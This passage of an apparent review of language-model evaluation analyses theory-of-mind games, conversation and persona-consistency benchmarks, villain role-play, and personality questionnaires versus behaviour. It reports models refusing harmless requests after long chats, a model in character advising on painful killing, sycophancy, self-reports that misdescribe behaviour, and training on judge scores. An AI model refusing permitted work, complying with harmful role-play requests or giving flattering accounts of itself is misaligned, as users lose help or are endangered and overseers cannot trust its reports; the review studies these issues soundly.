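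Lupu and colleagues compared the models with two simple programs based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Each program plays Alice by picking a hint from the 16 words closest to the keyword, and plays Bob by matching each hint to the closest keyword. Teams of these programs did better than any team of language models tested. The researchers also recorded ten games between human teams and a Llama model playing Eve, then replayed them with other players in Bob's place.

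| Bob | Games won | Bob's wrong guesses in ten games |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 17% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3% | 18.7 |
| Either embedding program | 0% | 20 |

The programs that had played well together lost every game with a human Alice. Success between similar players is therefore poor evidence that a model will coordinate with a person. The replays are somewhat unfair to the models, because a human Alice who saw Bob make a mistake would have adjusted her next hints. A version of Llama 3.1-8B that Sclar's team had trained on ExploreToM stories did no better than the original model as Bob and somewhat worse as Eve, another sign that the training did not carry over to new settings.

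The researchers then used the game for two theory-of-mind experiments. One copies a test in which a child finds pencils in a Smarties box and has to say what another child, who hasn't looked inside, will think it contains. In Decrypto, the model playing Eve guesses the keywords. Separate prompts, which don't show that guess, then reveal the real keywords and ask what the model had thought before, or what a second Eve would think. On the easier version, any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct, and most models did well, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On the harder version, the answer had to match the model's own earlier guess, and no model scored above 10%. But many people who understand false beliefs would also fail to reconstruct a wrong guess they couldn't see.

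In the other experiment, Alice predicts Eve's guess. Every model except Llama predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so only about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues conclude that the newer models failed to consider what Eve didn't know. However, if Eve is right about half the time, the true code will usually be her most likely guess, so a model that understood her position could name it on almost every turn. Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models'. Asking Alice for the probability that Eve is right would be a better test. The models' explanations are more convincing evidence for the conclusion. Eve has no earlier hints on the first turn and can only guess, but Llama was the only model to point this out.

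These results seem to conflict with de Haan's finding that thinking helps models with altered stories. But in the Decrypto games with people, the reasoning models Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 were also the best at intercepting codes, and Claude was the best Bob. The small version of DeepSeek-R1 in Riemer's experiment was also better at acting than at predicting. One possible explanation is that training on problems with checkable answers makes models better at winning, but not at describing what someone with less information would think. The evidence that it doesn't improve these descriptions is thin, given the problems with the tasks, and the models are now several generations old. Knowing that a model is a reasoning model doesn't tell an evaluator which kind of social test it will pass.

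### From a correct belief to a coordinated action

A player who knows what a partner believes may still need to communicate something to the partner, who then has to understand it. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests both the communication and the understanding. Two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. The first agent knows which one and has to help or mislead the second through movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. After ten rounds, the box closest to the second agent's path opens.

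Yan and colleagues tested models that process both images and text. They ran 200 trials per model, half with instructions to consider the other agent's beliefs and half without. The instructions produced no reliable change in the expected direction. Most of the models didn't give clear signals with their movement and gaze. A 14-billion-parameter InternVL model did, at least when cooperating, but the second agent, run by the same model, hardly responded to the signals. Its score was close to zero on a scale from 1 (always follows the signals) to −1 (always does the opposite). Several models favoured one box regardless of the signals.

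A separate system with a hand-built component for tracking beliefs managed both steps. It scored 0.90 when competing without considering beliefs and −0.44 when it tried to mislead. This shows that the task is possible, but not that language models in general would need such a component. The study used one scenario and tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, with no human participants. Its main score also measures whether a model behaves as the researchers' theory predicts. A competing agent not told to consider beliefs is expected to reveal the reward's location, so it would score lower if it misled its rival, even though that is the better way to play.

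*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts stronger models in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. In one task, an agent opens a fridge but never tells the teammates who need to know it is open. The researchers score whether the team completes the physical task, then ask each agent what another agent knows. Before accepting a task, they run it with all the private information revealed and reject it if the agents still fail. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible.

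Their main result is that on the hard tasks all seven models scored 0.0% for acting, although they averaged 45.0% on the questions about beliefs. But these figures follow different rules. The 0.0% counts a task only if the model completes it in all three attempts, and the 45.0% is the average for a single attempt. A model that completes 5% of tasks on a single attempt would almost never complete one three times running. Averaging single attempts for both measures gives a fairer comparison. For the four models with complete runs (Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, GPT-5.4 and o3), the averages are:

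| Tasks | Completed the task | Answered the belief question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 27% |
| Hard | 5% | 51% |

There is a large gap on the hard tasks but none on the standard ones. The way the tasks were written may explain some of this. An AI agent wrote them using earlier tasks as examples, and leading models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This is close to adversarial selection for failures to act, but not for wrong answers about beliefs. It doesn't explain why the answers about beliefs improved so much, and the hard tasks may have come with easier questions. The results show that models can state a belief and fail to act on it, but not that this gap is generally large.

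The failures are more useful to an evaluator than the totals. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven cases, an agent held back a fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its own part but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. Nell would make the same mistake if it moved Ruth's visit to Friday in the hospital's calendar and didn't tell her.

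### Scoring a whole conversation

All these tasks have a definite result, which most conversations lack. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, built an early general test of open-ended role-play, with 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Two agents each receive a character and a private goal, such as buying a chair for $80 when the seller wants $90, and talk for up to 20 turns. A judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions:

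- achieving its goal
- behaving believably
- gaining knowledge
- keeping secrets
- maintaining the relationship
- following social rules
- gaining money or other material benefits

GPT-4 served as the judge. For characters played by models, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 on goals but only 0.22 on secrets. When its scores differed from people's, they were more often too high than too low. A hospital could therefore put some trust in such a judge's score for whether Nell got Ruth to come on the right day, but much less in its score for whether Nell kept Daniel's confidences.

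On 20 hard scenarios, people averaged about 6 out of 10 for achieving their goals, and GPT-4 scored 4.85 when it talked to people. When bargaining as a buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering its target price, so any further haggling took it over that target. But Zhou, Zhu and colleagues chose those scenarios because they were hard for GPT-4, which probably exaggerates its disadvantage.

Scores also depended on the partner. In one scenario, GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend because Llama 2 kept ignoring its questions. But a stronger partner doesn't always lead to a higher score. In *SocialRL* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.66 out of 10 on goals in the full set of scenarios, but scored 8.88 with a small Qwen model and 8.22 with a copy of itself. Goals may be easier to achieve when the partner gives in.

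Later work corrected several weaknesses in this kind of test. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) examined simulations in which one model writes both sides of the conversation. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral achieved the characters' goals significantly better this way than when separate agents kept their goals private. In the bargaining scenarios, a single model writing both sides always reached a deal, while separate agents often left without one. A simulated chat in which one model writes Nell, Ruth and Daniel would therefore make Nell look more capable than it is. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) extended the test from single conversations to long series of them and found that models with a simple memory became worse at achieving their goals, while people continued to do well.

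Researchers now also train models on these scores, which makes the scores less useful as a test. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) uses the judge's goal score as the main reward. In *SocialRL*, a small model trained by the new method scored 5.94 on goals in the hard scenarios when talking to GPT-5.5, compared with 5.11 for a version trained another way. But its relationship score, on a scale from −5 to 5, was only 0.26, compared with 2.30 for the other version. An assistant trained like this might get Daniel to stop writing at midnight but leave him feeling worse.

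*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) scores models by the rules of 22 games, some involving deception, instead of using a judge. Ten models played every role against one another, so no model benefited from easy partners. Ratings in games with secret teams had a rank correlation of 0.87 with scores on FANToM, but also of 0.81 with a test of general knowledge, so the link may mostly reflect overall ability. Success at keeping a secret during play, which could be checked by rule in two games, was more specifically related to FANToM, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.91, compared with only 0.34 to 0.51 for general tests. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is some evidence that literal and functional theory of mind are more closely related than Riemer's experiments suggest.

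Scoring by rules still requires a decision about what counts as doing well. In a bargaining game, He and colleagues count whoever ends up with more as the winner. GPT-5-mini therefore did badly, because it accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half, although a smaller share can be better than no deal. In the same set of games, SOTOPIA's scoring method agreed with the results in 92.5% of comparisons between players, which is reassuring about using judges when there is a clear winner. A conversation with Daniel has no winner, so the hospital would need people to check the judge's scores on those chats. It could use a fixed rule for simpler matters, such as whether Nell gave Ruth the new date.

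## Checking whether an assigned persona stays consistent

A hospital could have one model play Ruth or Daniel to test Nell or to let new staff practise. Suppose the profile for this simulated Ruth describes her as a brisk, sociable and religious 52-year-old primary-school teacher with two children. If an hour later she mentions having three children, or becomes timid and rambling, the hospital is no longer testing Nell on the person it chose. The mistake about the children can be proved from the transcript, but deciding whether Ruth's personality has changed too much takes judgment.

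### Which parts of a persona can conflict

A persona's factual statements contradict each other if she says she has exactly two children and later says she has exactly three. A change of tone isn't a contradiction, because people write differently to a head nurse than to a brother. Traits and values rarely produce contradictions either, because a sociable woman may want an evening alone and a religious one may not have been to church for years. But a persona does contradict herself if she flatly denies an earlier statement, such as by saying that she believes in God and later that she never has.

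An evaluator who treats every tension within a persona as a fault will favour personas with fewer contradictions than real people have. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) trains models to play people with mixed attributes, such as a liberal with a high income, and acknowledges that training for consistency may artificially reconcile real contradictions.

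A persona without contradictions isn't necessarily portrayed well, because a model that hardly shows a persona has few chances to contradict it. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), one model plays a user and another operates a computer for that user. A judge found contradictions of the user's profile in 11.1% of runs. About half of them came from experts who, according to their profiles, wanted every detail but who asked for a brief answer, as a real expert might on a busy day. The same judge found that the models playing users clearly expressed only 15.4% of the profile's dimensions on average.

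### Recall and coherence

The simplest way to check the facts is to ask about each one separately: how old Ruth is, what her job is, how many children she has. The answers are all in the profile, which the model can reread before every reply, so these questions test recall.

A chain of questions soon goes beyond the profile. The simulated Ruth has to invent a school if the evaluator asks where she teaches. The evaluator can then ask when she started there, who was head teacher at the time and how she gets to work. Each invented answer limits what she can say later, so these questions test coherence, meaning whether she keeps a growing set of claims compatible with one another.

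*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026; a different team from FANToM's) builds its test around such chains. In one interview, a persona named a spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then dated the marriage to 2018. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three are not, so a grader that compares answers in pairs would miss the contradiction.

### How PICON questions a persona

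PICON takes its logic from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. PICON covers only the facts asserted by personas set in the real world, and leaves out their style, preferences, values and personality.

The session starts with ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, on topics such as year of birth, education, work and children. A model called the Questioner then asks 40 chained follow-up questions. Its instructions are to assume that the identity is false, keep each question to 15 words and pursue proper names. If the persona has a job, the Questioner might ask for the company, then the job title, the manager's name, the office and the route to work.

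Meanwhile, a second model picks out claims that a web search could check, such as the claim that the University of California, Berkeley offers a course called CS 161. PICON searches for the course and asks the persona whether the result is the course it meant. The search can show that the course exists, but PICON doesn't check claims about the speaker, such as whether the persona taught it. At the end, the Questioner repeats the ten opening questions. A person needs about 40 to 60 minutes for the 50 main questions.

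A third model grades the transcript. Internal consistency combines two rates, where T is the number of turns and t* is the first turn with a substantive answer:

S_coop = (turns with a substantive answer) / T

S_nc = 1 − (later turns that contradict an earlier one) / (T − t*)

IC = 2 · S_coop · S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

External consistency has the same form. Coverage, c, is the share of turns that contain a claim PICON could search for. The other rate, p, is the average share of confirmed claims in a turn that the web evidence did not refute:

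EC = 2pc / (p + c)

Retest consistency is the share of the m repeated questions that get the same answer in substance:

RC = (repeated questions with a matching answer) / m

### What the harmonic mean rewards

IC and EC are harmonic means, which stay low if either rate is low. Without this penalty, the safest strategy would be to not answer. A persona that answers 5% of the questions and never contradicts itself has an ordinary average of 0.53, but a harmonic mean of only 0.10.

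Now compare a persona that answers 60% of questions and is 95% free of contradiction with one that answers everything and is 80% free of contradiction:

2 × 0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 0.74

2 × 1.00 × 0.80 / (1.00 + 0.80) ≈ 0.89

Over 50 questions, the talkative persona contradicts itself about ten times and the reticent one two or three times, yet the talkative one scores higher. A researcher who wants simulated people to fill in a survey may prefer that ranking, because a missing answer is useless. The same ranking would mislead a hospital that trains doctors on simulated patients. A simulated patient can realistically forget a date, but the training fails if the patient denies any allergy and then describes a severe reaction to penicillin. A persona can also be right to refuse a question, as when the Questioner asks for a child's full name.

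The ranking depends on giving both rates equal weight. A weighted version is

1 / (w / S_nc + (1 − w) / S_coop)

Setting w to 0.5 gives PICON's formula. Setting it to 0.8 makes freedom from contradiction count four times as much as answering, and the reticent persona then scores 0.85 and the talkative one 0.83. An evaluator should choose the weight before seeing the results and report both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

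The contradiction rate also makes evasive personas look too consistent, because it includes turns on which the persona dodged the question, and a refusal doesn't count as a contradiction. Consistent LLM, one of the systems tested, had a contradiction rate of 4% but answered only 20% of the questions. If all its contradictions were in those answers, about one answer in five contradicted something it had said before.

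### Eight groups of personas and 63 people

Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight groups and gave 63 people the same interview. One group comes from Character.ai, a commercial service for chatting with characters, and two use the fine-tuned models OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM. The other five use Gemini 3 Flash with a profile or retrieved information about the person.

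| Group | Method | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | Prompt or retrieval | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | Prompt or retrieval | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | Commercial service | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | Prompt or retrieval | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | Prompt or retrieval | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
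| Twin 2K 500 | Prompt or retrieval | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | Fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | Fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

For an overall score, the researchers drew each group's three results as a triangle and compared the areas. As a share of the largest possible triangle, the area is (IC·EC + EC·RC + RC·IC) / 3. The averages in the table give 0.69 for people, 0.60 for Nemotron, 0.06 for Consistent LLM and 0.02 for OpenCharacter. No group matched the people overall, and the two fine-tuned groups scored lowest.

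People led on internal consistency because they gave substantive answers to 86% of the questions, more than any group of personas. They contradicted themselves in 6% of turns, while five of the eight groups did so in only 2% to 4%.

Character.ai's lead on external consistency needs similar care because it came from making more searchable claims. It made them in 66% of turns, compared with 51% for people, but web evidence refuted about 21% of its confirmed claims and only 5% of theirs. PICON also drops claims that the persona doesn't confirm, so a persona can avoid refutation by denying that it meant the thing PICON found. OpenCharacter rejected 77% of its own claims this way.

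The retest should have been easy, since the earlier answers were still in the conversation. People lost points mainly for replies such as "I already answered that", which the grader marked as inconsistent. The low-scoring groups changed basic facts. For example, one persona changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944. When the researchers asked the opening questions again in a new conversation, Character.ai's answers matched only 55% of the time, so long conversations can't be the only cause of the inconsistency.

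The five groups that used prompts or retrieval all ran on the same recent model, but the fine-tuned groups ran on their own models. Differences in coherence could therefore come from the method or from the strength of the underlying model, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning makes personas incoherent. Testing the same model with a persona's profile in its prompt, and again after fine-tuning on that persona, would separate the two effects.

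Ten personas per group are also too few to rank the top groups reliably. The researchers drew three more samples of ten from each of the six groups with larger pools. Descriptive Persona's internal consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and its external consistency rose from 0.59 to 0.66. With the new averages, its triangle has an area of 0.64, ahead of Nemotron's 0.62 and much closer to the people's 0.69. The fine-tuned groups remained far behind.

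The human results are a useful reference point, but they don't measure how consistent people are in general. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. Most of the 63 participants were in their twenties to forties, and a large share were from South Korea. Recruitment stopped once the averages had settled, but averages can settle even when the group is unusual. The statistical checks compared each pool of participants with the previous pool, whose members it included, so they were unlikely to find a difference. Participants also had to chat in English, which may have led some to misunderstand questions or cut answers short.

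The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.83 against 0.89 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance), but that check used only four transcripts. The grader also came from the same family as the model behind five of the groups, so a model from another family should grade a sample of the same interviews.

### Grading how a persona speaks and behaves

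PICON would give a perfect score to a simulated Ruth who kept her facts straight but spoke like a customer-service assistant. To catch the mismatch in voice, an evaluator has to grade style and behaviour without a contradiction to use as evidence.

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure persona consistency. For each of 200 personas, GPT-4o chose suitable settings from a list of 150, such as a wedding or a hiking trail, and wrote questions for five tasks. The model playing the persona had to choose an action, justify an action, speak in character, stay true to its profile and respond to provocation without becoming toxic. Two models graded each reply from 1 to 5, using a sample answer for every score.

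*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) points out that PersonaGym asks each question independently, so it can't detect when a persona's answers contradict each other. *Beyond Recall* (2026) adds that a model can maintain a person's voice without being able to predict that person's decisions. PersonaGym asks what its personas would do, but it has no real person's decisions to compare with the answers.

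PersonaGym's overall score also counts avoiding toxic language as fidelity to the persona, because it averages the toxicity task with the other four. Claude 3 Haiku, which often refused to play a role because it was an AI, scored 4.94 on that task but only 2.47 on justifying actions. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B tied at 4.49 overall, but without the toxicity task, Llama would have led by 4.43 to 4.37.

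The graders' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with human scores, measured on three models that were already old. In one failure, three models played a 22-year-old writer from London describing artwork. The graders gave the replies 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while people gave them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The graders seem to have rewarded competent prose, even though only one model used any British vernacular and none wrote as a writer might.

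Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, found the same weakness in newer judges, which often gave high marks to fluent replies that were out of character. In their method, PRISM, a model infers what kind of speaker a reply suggests, rather than judging directly whether the reply fits the persona. It considers how the speaker frames the task, how they relate to the other person, and their style. For each, the model chooses between a description that fits the persona (A), an unclear or mixed one (B) and an opposite one (C). For an agreeable character's attitude to the other person, these might be warm, flat and blunt.

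PRISM uses the probabilities the model gives to the three descriptions, not just its choice. If s(y) is the model's log-score for description y, then

q(A) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C))]

The final score is the average of q(A) over the three respects. If Ruth's reply gets 0.9 for framing, 0.3 for her attitude and 0.6 for style, it scores 0.6, and the separate figures show that her attitude is the main problem.

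The hardest of the three tests paired each in-character reply with two similar but wrong replies, such as one written for the same situation but a different trait. A judge succeeded only if it scored the right reply above both. PRISM, running on the open model Qwen2.5, succeeded 68.2% of the time. GPT-5.4, which reasoned step by step before scoring replies out of five, succeeded 46.6% of the time.

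Much of this gap comes from ties, which counted as failures. Marks out of five often tie, while probabilities almost never do. With half credit for ties, PRISM scored 80.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, and GPT-5.4 was ahead on the two easier tests. PRISM improved Qwen2.5, which scored 71.7% on the same measure when it graded directly. These results are good evidence that separate questions help a weaker judge, but not that PRISM is better than the strongest judges.

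PRISM can't check whether the facts in a reply are true or match earlier ones, and it may give Ruth a lower score for being curt on a day when anyone would be. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) test a persona by having the model act it out in a scene. They derived 1,000 profiles from blog posts and replaced private details. The model under test plays the protagonist, while other models play two or three supporting characters and run the setting. The scene can end once the protagonist has shown enough of its background, personality, values, interests and experiences. Judges then score the protagonist on eight measures, including accuracy, emotional expression, coherence and adaptability. Using a scene lets an evaluator see how a persona reacts when somebody disagrees with it or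 the situation changes, which separate questions can't show.

Three models act as judges, and a fourth settles large disagreements after reading their arguments. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.683 with human ratings, compared with 0.669 for one of its members, Qwen3-32B, on its own. Qwen3-32B agreed with people better than the panel did on four of the eight measures, including behavioural coherence (0.542 against 0.419), the measure closest to consistency. The extra judges therefore require more computation without clearly improving the consistency check.

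Qwen3-32B, one of the models under test, also played the supporting characters, so it helped create and grade its own scenes. Each run used only ten personas, and the leading models scored nearly the same, with GPT-5.1 averaging 3.963 and GPT-4.1 averaging 3.948. A measure of how rich the interaction was may reward a protagonist for doing more, even when the person in the profile would have kept quiet.

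For the simulated Ruth, the hospital could use PICON to check her facts and a PersonaArena scene to check her behaviour, then have people who know the profile rate a sample. Giving the model a personality questionnaire would take less effort, but would only show how the model describes her.

### When staying in character does harm

Another problem with the fidelity measures is that they reward a faithful portrayal whether or not the character behaves well. If the hospital's profile for Daniel says that he bullies staff when he is afraid, a model that plays him faithfully will bully them. This is useful in a training exercise with staff who have agreed to it. A companion app that played the same character to a lonely user could seriously harm that user and still score just as well.

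Models are worse at playing egoists and villains than good characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge deducted points each time a model departed from its character's traits. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 played two scheming rulers and turned their battle of wits into a shouting match.

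Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. Some of their figures are also hard to explain this way. Loyal characters lost more points than manipulative ones at all three moral levels where both traits appeared, yet safety training does not discourage loyalty. Another possible explanation is that subtle characters are harder to write.

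Long conversations show the conflict between fidelity and safety more directly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also included harmful requests in their experiments, where models gradually lost their assigned characters over a hundred rounds. At the start, models were more likely to comply with these requests when playing a character than when not. Asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 answered as the vampire Lestat and advised where to strike. After 102 rounds, it refused outright. Models refused more harmful requests as their fidelity fell, so a test of fidelity alone would have recorded the safer behaviour as a decline.

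Breaking character isn't always safer, however, so an evaluator can't assume that every refusal shows good judgment. In conversations about the characters themselves, the models also began to refuse harmless requests more often. Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped stage a fictional massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

Shi and colleagues leave open whether models should be able to play "evil" roles convincingly. The answer probably depends on who the model is talking to and what they have agreed to. Evaluators can at least keep the issue visible by scoring fidelity and harm separately instead of averaging them, and by listing beforehand the situations in which the model should step out of its role.

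For Nell, that list would include Daniel asking whether he is talking to a person, or saying that he is about to take his mother out of the hospital. If Nell then drops the cheerful coordinator's voice, says plainly that it is an AI and tells him to call the ward, it should not lose marks for consistency. The model that plays Daniel needs a different rule, because if it becomes polite as soon as Nell refuses him, Nell will pass without facing the pressure the hospital wanted to test it under.

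## Comparing personality questionnaires with behaviour

A personality questionnaire would give the hospital a profile of Nell within minutes, but most of the evidence since 2025 suggests that the profile would not show how Nell will treat Daniel at midnight. If the hospital had Nell rate statements such as "I stay calm in tense situations" from 1 to 5, the answers would describe a calm, honest and considerate assistant. Questions about one specific behaviour predict what an agent will do somewhat better than questions about broad traits.

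### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Most studies use questionnaires on the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The evaluator puts each statement into a prompt with a rating scale, then either asks the model to reply with a number or takes the number to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model's score for a trait is its average rating over that trait's statements.

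Researchers usually give a questionnaire to many people once each, but they can give it to one model thousands of times with small changes to the prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) created 1,250 prompt variations by combining 50 short self-descriptions, five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of wording the scale. Each of the 18 models they tested responded to 419 statements under every variation, one statement at a time so that no answer could influence another.

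Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, answered erratically, while the larger instruction-tuned models were much more consistent. The average correlation between a model's scores for the same trait on two different questionnaires was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B.

A model can answer a questionnaire consistently and still misdescribe its behaviour. Nell's answers are perfectly stable if it rates itself 5 for honesty every time, even when it lies to Daniel. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that psychologists therefore distinguish self-reports from ratings by other people and from records of what someone does. A model may also describe itself favourably because its developers trained it to write like a helpful assistant. It can learn how such an assistant describes itself without learning to behave that way under pressure.

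### The best case for questionnaires

Agreement between questionnaires is weak evidence about anything else, so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts. They used 2,250 prompts, each asking for a certain level of one trait, from extremely low to extremely high. A program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

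This is a strong result, but the same prompts shaped both the answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious will endorse questionnaire items about worrying a lot and will also write anxious posts, even if it has no lasting traits. The prompts also ranged from one extreme to the other, which tends to produce higher correlations than the ordinary differences between people. The experiment shows that researchers can use a questionnaire to check whether an assigned persona has affected a model's writing. It provides much less evidence about the default persona, or about choices that involve more than tone.

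Later work in favour of questionnaires has similar limits. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, claims reliable and valid measurements only for some models under specific prompts. Serapio-García, quoted by St John's College, Cambridge, describes the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour, which leaves open how well any given questionnaire predicts it. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) reports that interviews based on psychological theory made simulated people more varied and predicted behaviour related to personality. Such interviews could help a hospital build a convincing simulated Ruth, but the results aren't evidence about what Nell will do.

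### The Personality Illusion

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour directly. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses and pursue goals. The models then did four kinds of task adapted from psychology:

- **Risk:** The model says how many of 32 face-down cards it will turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card loses points and ends the game.
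- **Bias:** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups, such as Black and White.
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again when shown its answer. This gives two measures, one of whether its confidence matches its accuracy and one of whether its confidence stays the same.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

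Each model did 27 runs, covering three system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repeats. The researchers checked whether a model's self-ratings on a trait were associated with its behaviour on a task, and whether the direction matched human studies. About 24% of these associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The direction could also reverse between groups of models. Higher self-rated agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy among the small models but more among the large ones.

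The design made it hard to find a link between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Instruction tuning had already reduced the variation in Big Five answers by 40%, and if a model gives nearly the same answers on every run, there is little variation to compare with its behaviour.

A second experiment avoided this problem by changing the self-reports on purpose. The researchers told models to be, for example, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate". They then tested how well the questionnaire scores, or the sycophancy scores, revealed whether a model had received this persona. The coefficient was β = 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness and β = 0.03 for sycophancy. In this kind of analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β:

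e^3.95 ≈ 52

e^0.03 ≈ 1.03

The persona could therefore be identified almost perfectly from the questionnaire answers, but hardly at all from sycophancy. The sycophancy result depended somewhat on the wording of the persona prompt. Across three versions, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and some of the effects were significant. The self-report result is also less impressive than it looks, because a model told that it is compassionate and cooperative can repeat this when asked whether it is kind.

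### Larger models and the human standard

The larger models did better. Associations were in the same direction as in humans 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen-235B. Only Qwen-235B's result was clearly above chance. One such result among 12 models is weak evidence by itself, since there would be about a one in four chance of at least one model doing this well even if none had any real link.

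It is also debatable whether models should have to match the links found in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, notes that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 even in humans. If a model had a true correlation of 0.20, a study with 27 independent runs would find it statistically significant only about 17% of the time, so the 24% in the first study is not damaging. However, the estimated correlation would have the right sign about 84% of the time, and almost always when it was significant. Qwen-235B's 82% is close to what we would expect from a model as predictable as a person, but the 52% is far below it.

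The directions predicted from human research may not apply to these tasks, either. The expectation that agreeable people are more sycophantic comes partly from research on how candidates ingratiate themselves in job interviews, which is very different from answering yes or no to a moral dilemma. A link between self-ratings and behaviour could also be useful without matching the human one. If models that rated themselves as more agreeable were always less sycophantic, an evaluator could use the ratings to predict sycophancy. But the link reverses between small and large models, which suggests that no such rule holds.

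For the follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues asked more specific questions than those in a Big Five questionnaire. Instead of asking whether the model was cautious in general, for instance, they asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the new questions correlated with behaviour on risk, honesty and sycophancy at 0.40 on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits.

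Much of this success depended on the model seeing its own answers. The researchers repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The models' self-reports on sycophancy were fairly similar in both arrangements, but they behaved differently. Questions about deferring to others seem to have influenced whether a model then deferred. Over all the tasks, the link between Qwen-235B's self-reports and its behaviour fell from 0.72 to −0.14, so its good result in the first study does not justify trusting its self-reports in general. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link.

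The negative figures for bias mean that the more strongly a model's answers stated an intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people can't fully control stereotyped associations either. For a hospital, it would mean that the models with the most reassuring answers behaved worst.

### Questions written for models

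Questionnaires written for humans may fail because they cover the wrong topics. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five stable factors, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected the models' replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample on the same five factors.

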